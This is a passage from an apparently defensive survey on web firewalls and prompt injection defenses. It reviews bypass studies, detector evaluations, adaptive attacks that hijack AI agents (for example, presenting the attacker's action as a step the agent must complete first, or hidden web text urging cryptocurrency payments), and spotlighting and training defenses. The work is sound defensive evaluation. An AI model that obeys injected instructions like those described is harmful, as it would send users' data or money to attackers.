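Attackers can also get past a signature by leaving the attack text unchanged and altering the rest of the request. Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues (2025), in *WAFFLED*, started with simple attacks that the firewalls' standard rules blocked. An automated tool then altered the headers, separators and other structure, and sent 373,670 requests through five firewalls to small applications built with popular web frameworks.

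A web form can send its contents in several formats, each with its own way of marking where one field ends and the next begins. If a request uses unusual markings, the firewall may divide it in the wrong places and never examine the part with the attack, while the application may divide it correctly and process the attack.

The researchers confirmed 1,207 bypasses: 557 in JSON, 351 in multipart forms and 299 in XML. They counted a bypass only if the application behind the firewall recovered the attack text, because firewalls let through many garbled requests that no application can use. The researchers estimate that without this rule, more than half of the altered requests might have counted as successes.

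The total of 1,207 counts distinct bypasses for each pair of firewall and framework, so a trick that works on several pairs is counted more than once. It can't be turned into a bypass rate. Four of the five firewalls, from Cloudflare, Microsoft, Google and the ModSecurity project, had bypasses in their default settings. The paper's results list the fifth, Amazon's AWS WAF, as not bypassed, although the abstract attributes the bypasses to all five.

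To see whether attackers could use these bypasses on real sites, Akhavani and colleagues examined the password-reset pages of 100 popular websites, but had to exclude about half. Only two sites used multipart forms, but when the researchers converted ordinary form requests to the multipart format, more than 90% of sites accepted both formats. An attacker can therefore often choose the format that the firewall handles worst, even if the site never uses it. The researchers sent no attacks to these sites, so the 90% doesn't measure how many they could have broken into.

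To repair this weakness, Akhavani and colleagues built a program that checks multipart requests strictly against the published standard before the firewall examines them. The program rejected 55 of 63 requests that had bypassed a firewall and rewrote the other eight in a standard form. Cloudflare's firewall then blocked all eight. The drawback is that some customers may depend on software that sends irregular requests. Cloudflare told the researchers that it was working on a fix, and Microsoft was already replacing the affected rule set. An application can apply the same principle to prompt injection by converting each document to one plain form and giving that version to both the detector and the model.

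### Seventeen configurations and one XSS flaw

*Bypassing WAFs for Fun and JS Injection with Parameter Pollution* (Mendes, 2025) describes a similar mismatch, which the security-testing company Ethiack found while testing a client's site. The site had an XSS flaw behind a very strict firewall. A web request can contain the same field more than once. Microsoft's ASP.NET framework joins the repeated values into one, while a firewall typically checks each value separately. An attacker can therefore split a script into pieces that look harmless until the application joins them.

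Mendes tried three hand-made inputs on 17 firewall configurations. The simplest, which used no splitting, got past three configurations (17.6%). A split version got past nine, and the hardest got past 12 (70.6%).

Five configurations blocked all three inputs: Google Cloud Armor, Microsoft's Azure WAF, and three settings of open-appsec, a firewall based on machine learning. Ethiack then ran its automated attack tool against these five. The tool got past Azure with a simple input that the human testers had overlooked, and got past one of the open-appsec settings in only 30 seconds. When the testers generated enough traffic for open-appsec to start blocking that attack, the tool switched to a close variant and got through almost at once. It also got past the other two open-appsec settings, but never Google Cloud Armor. SC Media UK reports that the manual inputs and the tool together got past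 94% of configurations, which is 16 of 17.

Ethiack sells automated testing, and it chose which configurations to include. Five of the 17 were different rule sets on Amazon's firewall and three were settings of open-appsec, so another selection could have produced quite different percentages. Google's firewall ran with every rule at maximum sensitivity, while many of the others ran with default settings. Ethiack didn't measure false alarms, so the results don't show whether a real shop could operate with Google's settings.

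The two bypass studies rank the firewalls in almost opposite order. In *WAFFLED*, Akhavani and colleagues bypassed every firewall they tested except Amazon's, but all three of Mendes's inputs got past Amazon's own managed rules. Google's firewall held against Ethiack but was bypassed in *WAFFLED*, where it ran at its lowest sensitivity. A product that blocks one family of attacks may still be weak against another, so a single test is a poor basis for choosing between vendors.

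### Servers that attackers can reach directly

A firewall can only block requests that pass through it. Cloud firewalls usually rely on a change to the site's entry in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book, so that visitors reach the firewall company's network first. That network inspects each request and forwards the acceptable ones to the site's own server. But the server still has its own address, and an attacker who finds it can bypass the firewall if the server accepts connections from anyone.

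Vissers, Van Goethem and colleagues (2015), in *Maneuvering Around Clouds*, checked 17,877 websites behind five such providers. They looked for possible server addresses, tried to load each site's front page from them, and compared the result with the page ordinary visitors get. They found a working address for 71.5% of the sites. All the sites had used their provider for at least six months, so none were new trial customers.

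Most of the leaks came from things site owners had left in place. Records of old addresses exposed 40.5% of the sites, because the owners had kept the same server address after they bought the protection. Subdomains exposed 43.4%. Many owners had created one to upload files or read email without going through the firewall. On 3,583 sites the exposed subdomain was called "direct", a name that owners had apparently copied from an example in Cloudflare's old setup instructions and never changed.

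The rates for individual providers ranged from 52.0% to 92.0%, but they aren't a ranking of firewall quality. The 92.0% was for DOSarrest, where most of the sites exposed through old address records belonged to one company that held many unused domains. As with CSP policies that many hosts share, one customer's mistake can largely determine a percentage.

Later evidence shows that the problem persists but shows no clear trend. For its *BreakingWAF Technical Analysis* (2024), the security company Zafran examined the domains of Fortune 1000 companies, the largest in the United States by revenue. It found about 140,000 domains behind cloud firewalls or similar services. It first matched about 8,000 of them to servers that might be exposed, and after further checks it had high confidence that 2,028 of them, belonging to 135 companies, were exposed.

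That is about 1.4% of the protected domains, far below the 71.5% in 2015. However, Zafran used only one method, matching the security certificates that servers present on the standard port, while Vissers and colleagues combined eight. Certificates alone exposed 9.1% of the sites in the older study. Zafran's companies are also much larger than those behind the typical site in that study. The fall from 9.1% to 1.4% may reflect better practice, richer companies or both.

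The reliable fix is to make the server refuse connections that don't come from the firewall, and customers have to set this up themselves. Zafran sampled 1,000 reachable servers that used a Cloudflare certificate for this connection, and only about 13% seemed to require proof that a request came from Cloudflare. The sample probably understates the share of protected servers, because the scan would have missed any that don't respond to unknown addresses.

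The iVote election system in Western Australia had this fault when voting opened. *A Trustworthy Electronic Voting System for Australian Federal Elections* (2018) reports that its operators hadn't correctly restricted direct connections, so for several days an attacker who knew the server's address could have flooded it with traffic despite its cloud protection.

A provider can also cause the leak. *Detecting and Measuring Security Implications of Entangled Domain Verification in CDN* (2024) found three providers that pointed a site's domain directly at its server when the customer left. Anyone who recorded the address then could later bypass the next provider's protection. In December 2025, Ullrich's *Attempts to Bypass CDNs* still described reachable servers as a significant weakness of this kind of setup.

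None of these failures involved a clever attack on a rule. An AI assistant has a similar gap if its detector checks incoming email but calendar invitations reach the model unchecked. A vendor's test of the detector would miss this gap, because the test would send every attack through the detector.

### Firewalls that only log

Like CSP, firewalls often have a mode that records violations without blocking them. Operators often start a new firewall in this mode to find false alarms before they affect customers, but they can forget to turn blocking on afterward.

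The OWASP CRS documentation shows how easily this can happen. It gives new users a sample configuration and says that starting it will "instantly provide the protection" of the latest rules, but the sample sets the firewall to detection only. If an operator copies it and changes only the site's address, the firewall will log attacks but let them all reach the application. The same guide recommends sending a fake attack after installation, a one-minute test that would expose the mistake because a firewall in blocking mode should return an error.

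No one seems to have published a count of firewalls left in this mode. Outsiders would struggle to make one because they would have to send attacks to other people's sites and see which got through. The share could be small or large, so a buyer has to check each installation.

Attackers can use blocking to hide legitimate content. By default, the CRS also inspects the pages a site sends out, in case an attacker is extracting data. The OWASP CRS project warns that someone could post a blog comment designed to trigger those rules, making the firewall block the whole post for everyone. The project keeps the rules on because it considers the attacks they stop more harmful. If a prompt injection detector drops flagged documents, someone could similarly hide a document from an assistant by adding text that triggers the detector.

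### Filters inside the browser

Browser makers also tried filtering. Microsoft added an XSS filter to Internet Explorer 8 in 2009, and Google added one called the XSS Auditor to Chrome in 2010. Both compared the request the browser sent with the page that came back. If a script appeared in both, the filter blocked the script on the assumption that an attacker had planted it in a link. Neither filter was built to catch the malicious comment on the recipe site, because its script was already stored there and didn't appear in later visitors' requests.

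Daniel Bates, Adam Barth and Collin Jackson presented the Auditor's design in *Regular Expressions Considered Harmful in Client-Side XSS Filters* (2010). They found that earlier filters were too slow or too easy to evade, and that some could create flaws in sites that had none. Their filter examined scripts after the browser had parsed the page but before it ran them. This avoided much of the trouble that firewalls have, because the filter did not have to guess how the browser would interpret the page.

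The browser filter still had to guess where a script came from by comparing it with the text of the request. In *Precise Client-Side Protection against DOM-based Cross-Site Scripting* (2014), Ben Stock and colleagues tested the filter on 1,602 real flaws in which a page's own script mishandles an attacker's text, and they bypassed it in 73% of cases. Sites often alter or combine a visitor's input before using it, so the script that runs may no longer match the request.

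Microsoft dropped its filter from the Edge browser in 2018, and Google removed the Auditor from Chrome in 2019. Chrome's developers said they removed it because bypasses were common, it broke some legitimate sites, and attackers could use its reactions to learn about pages on other sites. Google's security staff had spent three months reviewing the XSS bugs in the company's products that triggered the Auditor, and had found a bypass for every one. They complained that it was hard to persuade developers to fix a bug when the browser appeared to have stopped the attack, so the filter made it harder to maintain the earlier and better defense of fixing the code.

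### What a firewall is good for

Most of these bypasses took deliberate work by skilled people, but much of the hostile traffic on the web comes from automated scanners that send the same known attacks to every site they can find. A static test is a reasonable guide to how well a firewall will stop these attacks. At level 1, the CRS caught 792 of Burp's 901 inputs. In *WAPP*, version 4.25.0 blocked the standard forms of SQL injection, XSS and an attack on the server's files. Even in Ethiack's test, 14 of 17 configurations stopped the simplest input.

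How much a firewall helps depends on how many inputs the scanner sends to each site. If the scanner tries one known attack and moves on, a firewall that catches 87.9% of inputs prevents most break-ins. If it sends all 901 inputs to the same vulnerable site, 109 get through, and one may be enough to break in. The firewall can still help by banning the sender after the first few blocked requests, unless the attacker keeps changing addresses.

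A firewall also helps when a new flaw becomes public and sites haven't yet installed the patch. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organizations took about 55 days after a patch was available to fix half of their critical vulnerabilities on the US government's list of flaws under active attack. The median time until mass exploitation became visible was five days. A firewall company can write one rule and apply it to all its customers without touching their applications, as several did in December 2025 for React2Shell, a serious flaw in a popular web framework.

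Such a rule only has to work until the site's developers install the patch. Mendes likewise warns against using a WAF as the fix for insecure code. A new detector rule can similarly give developers time when somebody discovers a new prompt injection technique. But David C doubts that developers will ever fully fix the underlying weakness in language models, so a detector may have to keep working indefinitely.

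## Judging a prompt injection detector

Ordinary documents are full of instructions, such as a colleague's emailed request to forward a file or the step in a recipe to preheat the oven. A detector has to pick out the rare instruction that somebody aimed at the model.

### How detectors decide

The simplest detectors use rules that search text for phrases common in known attacks, such as a request to disregard earlier instructions. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested this approach in prompt-shield, an open-source detector that Munirathinam develops. With rules alone, prompt-shield caught 64.0%, 55.2% and 85.2% of the attacks in three collections totaling 8,276 attacks. It caught about 92% of the attacks that openly told the model to override its instructions, but only 35% to 45% of subtler ones that lacked such wording.

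Other detectors are small classifiers, trained on examples that people have labeled harmless or hostile. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 comes in versions with 22 million and 86 million parameters, far fewer than the models it protects. A classifier can recognize reworded attacks that aren't covered by any rule. But it can also learn to associate certain words with attacks, and then it flags harmless questions about prompt injection. A test set called NotInject checks for this with 339 harmless texts that use the vocabulary of attacks. When Munirathinam added a new detection method to prompt-shield, false alarms on this set rose from 0.9% to 3.8%.

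A third approach is to have a second language model judge the text. It may return only a verdict, or it may delete the passages it flags as hostile, as the tool PromptArmor does. A large model should interpret the meaning of a sentence better than a small classifier, but it delays every document.

The last kind of detector plants a secret and checks whether it survives. Data Sentinel gives a test model a secret word and tells it to repeat the word while ignoring the document. If the model doesn't repeat the word, the document has probably taken control of it. MELON, a related check, runs the assistant twice, replacing the user's request with a harmless request for a summary in the second run. If the user asked for a meeting room and the assistant tries to email a stranger in both runs, the email can't have come from the user's request, so MELON flags it. Both checks work best when the attacker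 doesn't expect them.

### Twelve defenses, attacked one at a time

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of these designs, and is the twelve-defense study that Narisetty and colleagues cite. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations wrote it, and it later appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. Six of the twelve defenses are detectors. Four classify text (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor), and the other two are Data Sentinel and MELON. The remaining six defenses change the prompt, as spotlighting does, or train the model on known attacks.

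The researchers used four families of attack. Gradient attacks use the model's internal calculations to choose changes in wording. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for success. In search attacks, a language model keeps rewriting the most promising attempts. In the fourth family, people write the attacks themselves. All four repeatedly propose attacks, score them, keep the best and revise. The researchers tested each of the twelve defenses with the attacks they expected to work against it, often on the benchmark its inventors had used, so the study doesn't rank the defenses.

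For five of the detectors, they ran an automated search on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office tasks with tools and some of the material it reads contains an injection. The search covered 80 cases, with up to 800 queries for each. For the classifiers, the attacker also saw the detector's verdict and confidence score. These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model:

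| Detector | Attack success, fixed attack | Attack success, adaptive search | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard resisted attacks best, but with it the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%. Nasr and colleagues doubt that its resistance would last if someone tuned it to a tolerable rate of false alarms. Changing the model helped almost as much, with a far smaller drop in completed tasks. With GPT-5 Mini and no detector, the attack search succeeded in 75% of cases and the agent completed 72% of its tasks. Adding PromptGuard did not change the search's success rate, while adding PIGuard lowered it to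 49%.

The detectors slowed the search. Among successful searches, the median number of queries before the first success rose from 13 to between 20 and 46. This delay matters mainly where the application blocks a sender after a few flagged messages.

Many of the successful attacks read like routine office notes. They contained no obvious threat or open attempt to override anything, so a detector strict enough to flag them would also flag many genuine notes. Data Sentinel failed in every case tested because the attacks redefined the model's task in a way that left the secret word intact. MELON was vulnerable because it relies on an injection acting the same way in both runs. On the Llama 3.3 70B model, the search reached a 76% success rate without information about how MELON worked and 95% with full information.

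Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but they didn't know which model they faced or that a defense might be active. Collectively, they beat every challenge. In the 29 scenarios that both the contest and the automated search covered, the search succeeded in 69% and the participants in 100%.

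The comparison favors the participants, because hundreds of people could attempt a scenario while the search had one run at it. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search beat the other two. Still, a defense that survives an automated search may fail when enough people attack it, and a popular product will attract many attackers.

In the contest, 9.3% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% succeeded with it. The detector probably didn't help the attackers. Both challenges used the same task, so some people may have solved the version without PromptGuard first and then reused their solution. When anyone can submit as often as they like, the share of successful submissions depends heavily on who took part.

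### An attacker who sees less

Real attackers may rarely get 800 queries and a view of the detector's confidence score. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defenses against a more limited attacker. This automated attacker is told only whether an injection worked, not which defense is running or what the user will ask. It gets six rounds of revision to write one text that works on several users' requests.

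With GPT-4o-mini and no defense, this attacker succeeded in 52.4% of cases. PIGuard blocked all of the benchmark's fixed attacks but let through 28.0% of the adaptive ones. The share of attacks that got through rose from 7.2% to 15.4% for Protect AI, and from 12.6% to 33.4% for DataFilter, a model that strips suspected injections out of the text. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is more resistant, PIGuard let through only 4.6% of the adaptive attacks.

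A detector can provide real protection against an attacker with little information. PIGuard cut the attack success rate on GPT-4o-mini nearly in half. The loss of usefulness was again large, since PIGuard and Protect AI lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half on every model.

The word "adaptive" in a supplier's report isn't much evidence of a strong test either. Ma and colleagues ran four earlier adaptive attacks with the same number of tries, and the best of them succeeded against DataFilter in 5.7% of cases. A supplier who had used those attacks could have truthfully reported that adaptive attacks succeeded less than 6% of the time, even though a better attack reached 33.4%.

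An attack's success depends on the user's request as well as the attack. Ma and colleagues sorted requests by how much they leave to outside text. A request to change the user's address to a given street leaves nothing open. A request to pay the bill in a certain file leaves the amount and the payee to the file. A request to do everything on a to-do list leaves the choice of action to the list. With PIGuard guarding GPT-4o-mini, adaptive attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the request specified everything and in 54.2% when it left the action open.

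An assistant expects to find instructions on a to-do list. An extra item planted by an outsider can look like all the others, which leaves a detector no way to tell it apart. A company whose staff mostly ask for summaries should therefore expect different results from one whose staff hand over their task lists, even if both use the same detector.

### Good scores on one benchmark, poor scores on the next

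Geng and colleagues used their PIArena platform to test the same detectors on several benchmarks, and the scores were unstable across them. In the table, OPI and SEP are older benchmarks of general tasks such as question answering and summarization. The two columns before the last use the platform's own data, first with plain injected requests and then with an attack that adapts to the defense. The last column is the average score on ordinary tasks without an attack.

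| Defense | OPI | SEP | AgentDojo | Own data, plain | Own data, adaptive | Task score, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 72% | 42% | 56% | 99% | 0.74 |
| PIGuard | 0% | 0% | 15% | 27% | 79% | 0.72 |
| PromptGuard | 0% | 0% | 22% | 30% | 92% | 0.66 |
| Data Sentinel | 0% | 29% | 32% | 26% | 45% | 0.55 |
| PromptArmor | 31% | 69% | 6% | 50% | 92% | 0.74 |
| Attention Tracker | 0% | 0% | 6% | 0% | 1% | 0.15 |

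PIGuard and PromptGuard look perfect on the two older benchmarks. One likely reason is that older benchmarks often inject requests unrelated to the document, such as a question about the world's longest river. Geng and colleagues wrote injections that fit the document and served a plausible criminal purpose, such as adding a phishing link or a false message about an unpaid bill.

PromptArmor shows the opposite pattern, with poor results on the older benchmarks and good ones on AgentDojo. Part of that difference may come from the model that answered the requests, which was GPT-4o on AgentDojo and a small Qwen model on the others. Attention Tracker stopped nearly every attack because it flagged nearly everything. A detector that blocks every document has a 0% attack success rate, so that rate is only informative alongside the score on ordinary work.

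Document length also affects how well a detector works. On short encyclopedia passages, a standard fixed attack never got past PIGuard or PromptGuard. On long government reports, the same attack succeeded in 72% of cases with PIGuard and 83% with PromptGuard. A classifier that reads only part of a long document, or averages over all of it, would produce this pattern. Data Sentinel instead raised false alarms on one long-text task, which helped cut its score from 1.0 to 0.08.

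False alarm rates carry over from one dataset to another no better than detection rates do. PIGuard lowered the score by only 0.02 points on the platform's own data, but Nasr and colleagues found that it nearly halved the number of tasks completed on AgentDojo. AgentDojo's bills, messages and task lists contain more instructions than an encyclopedia does.

Some attacks also contain no instruction. Geng and colleagues planted false facts in documents that a model used to answer questions. The model gave the attacker's answer in 81% of cases, both without a defense and with PIGuard. A detector would need the correct answer to catch these attacks.

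Developers rarely publish failures like these in their own products, but Munirathinam did so for prompt-shield. One of its methods, which looks for a sudden change in writing style, scored perfectly on test data that Munirathinam had generated but caught none of the 30 injections in a new set of 50 business documents. Another method caught 19 of 20 attacks, but none after an attacker who knew its table of word substitutions rewrote them.

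### One injection in 10,000 documents

Even a detector whose test results hold up can be hard to live with, because injections are rare. Take an assistant that processes 10,000 documents, one of which contains an injection. Its detector catches 90% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of clean documents. On average it will catch 0.9 injections and flag about 100 clean documents. If *r* is the share of documents with an injection, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the chance that a flagged document really contains an injection is

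$$\frac{rd}{rd + (1 - r)f} = \frac{0.0001 \times 0.9}{0.0001 \times 0.9 + 0.9999 \times 0.01} \approx 0.9\%.$$

Catching every injection would raise the share of alarms that are genuine to only 1.0%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 8%. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the detector could flag no more than about one clean document in 11,000.

For someone who receives 100 emails a day, this means one false alarm a day and one injection roughly every hundred days. If the assistant silently drops flagged emails, the user loses about a hundred legitimate ones for each attack. If it asks the user to check them, the user will approve about a hundred harmless emails before a dangerous one arrives, and will probably approve that one too. False alarms would be less disruptive if the assistant could still summarize a flagged email but couldn't send anything until the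 user made a new request.

### Injections on the live web

Nobody has published a comparable rate for email, but Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang estimate one for public web pages in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026). They searched 1.2 billion web addresses in the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, then reviewed the matches. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. At that rate, the detector in the example would flag almost 1,400 clean pages for every injected page it caught.

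The phrase search did much better. It matched 20,350 pages, and nearly half of them contained an injection. The rest were mostly pages such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. Fewer than one in 100,000 of the pages searched was a false alarm, which is the main advantage of narrow rules when attacks are rare. But the search could find only familiar English wording, so the true number of injections must be higher.

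Most of the injections were crude. Khodayari and colleagues added results from two search engines for internet-connected servers, which brought the total to 15,387 injections. 54 templates accounted for 95% of them, and the most common one asks the model for random numbers. More than half of the injections tried to spoil an AI system's output, usually with nonsense. Thousands more came from site owners who wanted to keep AI crawlers away from their content or to expose automated visitors, and only 13 tried to extract secrets.

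These injections rarely worked. Khodayari and colleagues gave 100 of them to 13 models in four page formats and asked for summaries. Small models followed the injections up to 8% of the time when they received plain text, and closed commercial models did so in 5 of 800 runs. In six runs, the model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway. Since the models could only write summaries, the test can't show what an agent with access to email or payments would have done.

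In April 2026 Google reported a similar sweep of Common Crawl. It found pranks, attempts to win better treatment in AI search results, and a few attempts at data theft or vandalism, none of which used the advanced techniques that researchers had published in 2025. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, although Google gave no absolute numbers. Researchers at the security company Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organized tooling, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

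Reports from the summer describe more serious intent. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. Web archives are also a poor place to look for the best attacks, because they contain no private email and few pages behind a login, and a site can show its injection only to AI agents.

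### Crude attacks and the firewall comparison

The best argument for buying a detector is that most attackers are much less capable than Nasr and colleagues, who call detectors useful against unsophisticated and opportunistic attacks. The web measurements support this. If 54 templates cover 95% of known injections, even a list of rules should stop most of them, although the search that found these injections looked for known phrases and so would miss attacks worded differently. Firewalls are useful in a similar way, because they stop automated scanners.

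A firewall, however, often protects an application that would fall to the simplest attack, whereas many language models resist simple attacks on their own. With no detector in place, AgentDojo's fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini in Nasr and colleagues' test, and it succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 0.3% of Ma and colleagues' cases. In those tests, there were almost no successful attacks for a detector to prevent.

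That resistance depends on what the attacker asks for. Geng and colleagues tested plain requests that only tried to change the text of an answer, and these succeeded against GPT-5 in 70% of cases and against Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 31%. A detector may therefore add a lot to a system that summarizes web pages for customers and very little to an agent whose model already refuses crude requests to misuse its tools. Newer models will again change how much a detector adds, so a buyer has to measure how well the model resists injections without a detector before paying for one.

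Like the Core Rule Set, detectors get much worse when attackers adapt. Training on rewritten attacks recovered much of the lost detection for SQL injection, but it is less clear that this will work for prompt injection. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, Zorz (2026) reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of attacks may be one attack repeated. The research was on agents, but a classifier trained on such a collection could easily have the same problem.

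### What to ask a supplier

A single detection rate tells a buyer very little. These questions should get more useful answers:

- How often do attacks succeed against our model without the detector, and how often with it? The answer should cover the actions we care about, such as sending data or making payments.
- Who attacked the detector, how many attempts did they get, and what could they see? A good answer includes skilled people as well as software, and an attacker who has practiced on a copy of the product.
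- How many different kinds of attack did the test contain? Ten thousand variants of one template count as one kind.
- Did the test examples come from the same collection as the training examples? Munirathinam cites a classifier with 98.49% accuracy and a 0.5% false alarm rate on 465 such records, and cautions against expecting the same on unfamiliar text.
- What is the false alarm rate on our own documents, at the same threshold that produced the advertised detection rate? A sample of a few thousand should include long reports, task lists and the security team's email.
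- How does the detector handle a document longer than its input limit?
- What does the application do with a flagged document, and can a user get a wrongly flagged one back?
- When somebody reports a new bypass, how soon do customers get an update, and does the supplier measure false alarms again before releasing it?

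## Judging spotlighting and other ways of marking untrusted text

Unlike a detector, marking doesn't require deciding which documents are hostile. The application marks everything that came from outside. Because marking blocks no documents, it doesn't produce false alarms that far outnumber the rare real injections, as a detector can. But its success depends entirely on whether the model uses the marked text as information without obeying it.

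### Marks, repetition and ranking

Spotlighting has three forms. Delimiting marks only the two ends of an outsider's email, while datamarking and encoding change the text throughout. Hines and colleagues advise against delimiting, because an attacker who learns the closing symbol can put it in the email and make the rest appear to lie outside the untrusted part. The apostrophe in O'Brien's name can likewise end the quoted text early in a badly built database command. For datamarking, they suggest a new random marker for each request. If the marker has *k* characters drawn from a set of *N*, a single guess is right with probability $1/N^k$, or one in 3.2 million for five characters from a set of 20. The mark is therefore very hard to forge, but the attacker may not need to forge it, because the model can still follow instructions in an email that carries the correct mark on every word.

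Repetition, also called sandwiching, adds the user's request again after the untrusted text, such as an outsider's email. The model then processes the email between two copies of the request.

A model's developer can also train it to rank instructions by their source. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, credit this idea to a 2024 paper by Eric Wallace and colleagues. In OpenAI's version, the system message ranks first, then the developer, then the user, and last the tools, whose output includes web pages and emails. The rule for combining them is

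$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if some answer satisfies both,} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $B_{i-1}$ is the set of answers that the higher-ranked sources allow and $C_i$ is the set that source *i* asks for. If the system prompt requires English and an email asks for French, no answer satisfies both, so the model ignores the email.

Read literally, this rule only settles conflicts. If the user asks for a summary and the email asks the assistant to send a copy to an outside address, the assistant can do both without breaking the rule. To prevent that, either a higher-ranked source has to forbid sending, or the email must have no authority. In their summary of several vendors' documents, Damianakis and Psounis list tool outputs, web pages and uploaded files as having no authority.

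### Good results against fixed attacks

Hines and colleagues tested spotlighting on 1,000 synthetic documents, each with a planted instruction to drop the task and answer with a single keyword. They counted an attack as successful only if the model answered with the keyword alone, so a summary that also mentioned the keyword counted as a failed attack.

Telling GPT-3.5 Turbo not to obey instructions in the document had almost no effect on the attack success rate. Adding delimiters cut it roughly in half, from about 60%. Datamarking lowered it to 3.1% for summarization and 8.0% for question answering, and encoding to 0.0% and 1.8%. For GPT-4 with datamarking, the rate was 1.0% on question answering.

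Datamarking didn't reduce GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on four standard language tests, but encoding reduced them a lot because the model made decoding mistakes. GPT-4 handled encoded text well on most of the tests. Hines and colleagues therefore recommended encoding only for the most capable models of the time.

These are good results for a few lines of code, but all 1,000 attacks were variations on one crude request. Hines and colleagues also admit that they don't clearly understand why spotlighting helps.

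More recent models still benefit against a fixed attack, though less dramatically. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) compares delimiting and repetition on three models with downloadable weights:

| Model | Attack success: no defense | Delimiting | Repetition | Tasks completed without attack: no defense | Delimiting | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
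| gpt-oss-120b | 26.5% | 23.3% | 14.8% | 61.9% | 70.1% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.2% | 13.2% | 11.8% | 49.5% | 50.5% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 29.8% | 25.1% | 16.9% | 83.5% | 80.4% | 77.3% |

Repetition cut attack success by a little under half on every model. Its effect on ordinary work is less clear. The completion rates are all multiples of 1/97, so there were probably 97 tasks, and the changes of one to eight tasks could be partly chance.

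Repetition seems to weaken as documents get longer. In *MINE* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B with repetition followed 16.3% of injections in short passages and 39.8% in longer ones. The attacker in that test wrote the injections to get past a different defense, the one the paper introduces, so an attacker who targeted repetition would probably do better.

### What adaptive attackers did to the marks

Nasr and colleagues ran that stronger test in their study of twelve defenses. With AgentDojo's fixed attacks, attack success rates against spotlighting and repetition were as low as 1%. Their adaptive search raised both rates above 95%. In the human contest, participants produced 265 successful attacks against spotlighting and 178 against repetition. Those counts don't show that repetition is better, since they depend on how many people tried each challenge and how often.

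The same kinds of attack worked with and without these defenses. One successful injection presented the attacker's action as a step the assistant had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request doesn't help much against that, because the false step appears necessary to fulfill the request. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), the strongest defenses that relied on the model held for 247 to 277 rounds of attack and then collapsed.

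Spotlighting can also stop working when the model changes. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* reports tests with three automated attack methods aimed at extracting a user's passport number. The attacks in the first three rows were optimized against the model without spotlighting. Each row gives the range across the three methods.

| Model with spotlighting | Where the injection was | Attack | Attack success rate |
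|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Email | Not adapted | 0% to 3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Email | Not adapted | 3.4% to 33.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 | Calendar event | Not adapted | 13.0% to 75.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 | Calendar event | Adapted to spotlighting | 64.8% to 82.4% |

The switch from email to calendar may explain part of the rise between versions. Still, a team that tested spotlighting on Gemini 1.5 Flash and then upgraded would have been relying on badly outdated results about its protection. Google DeepMind's researchers recommend a fresh evaluation for every new model.

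They also found that spotlighting worked mainly by breaking up the attacker's words, which made the model less likely to recognize an instruction. They expect it to do worse in languages such as Chinese and Japanese, where a single character can stand for a word. If they are right, the marks in their version protected the model more by slightly garbling the text than by labeling it, so a model that reads garbled text better would get less protection.

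The position of a defensive instruction matters too. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, one attack succeeded 98.2% of the time when a description of prompt injection came before the email, and 63.4% when it came after. A warning after the untrusted text not to reveal private information held the success rate of the best adaptive attack on Gemini 2.0 to 10.8%. But that warning would also hinder a user who wants the assistant to send a passport number to a hotel. The researchers suspect that the warning suits their simple test, in which the attacker needs only one extra action, and might fail in longer tasks.

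### Training models to resist

Training models to resist injections has also worked well against fixed attacks but less well against new ones. Meta SecAlign, a model trained this way, had an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and Nasr and colleagues raised it to 96%. Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks paired with safe responses. Attacks collected against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. New attacks optimized against Gemini 2.5 succeeded 53.6% of the time in the email scenario and 94.6% in the calendar scenario. When the researchers added the warning after the untrusted text, the calendar rate dropped to 6.2%, lower than either defense achieved alone.

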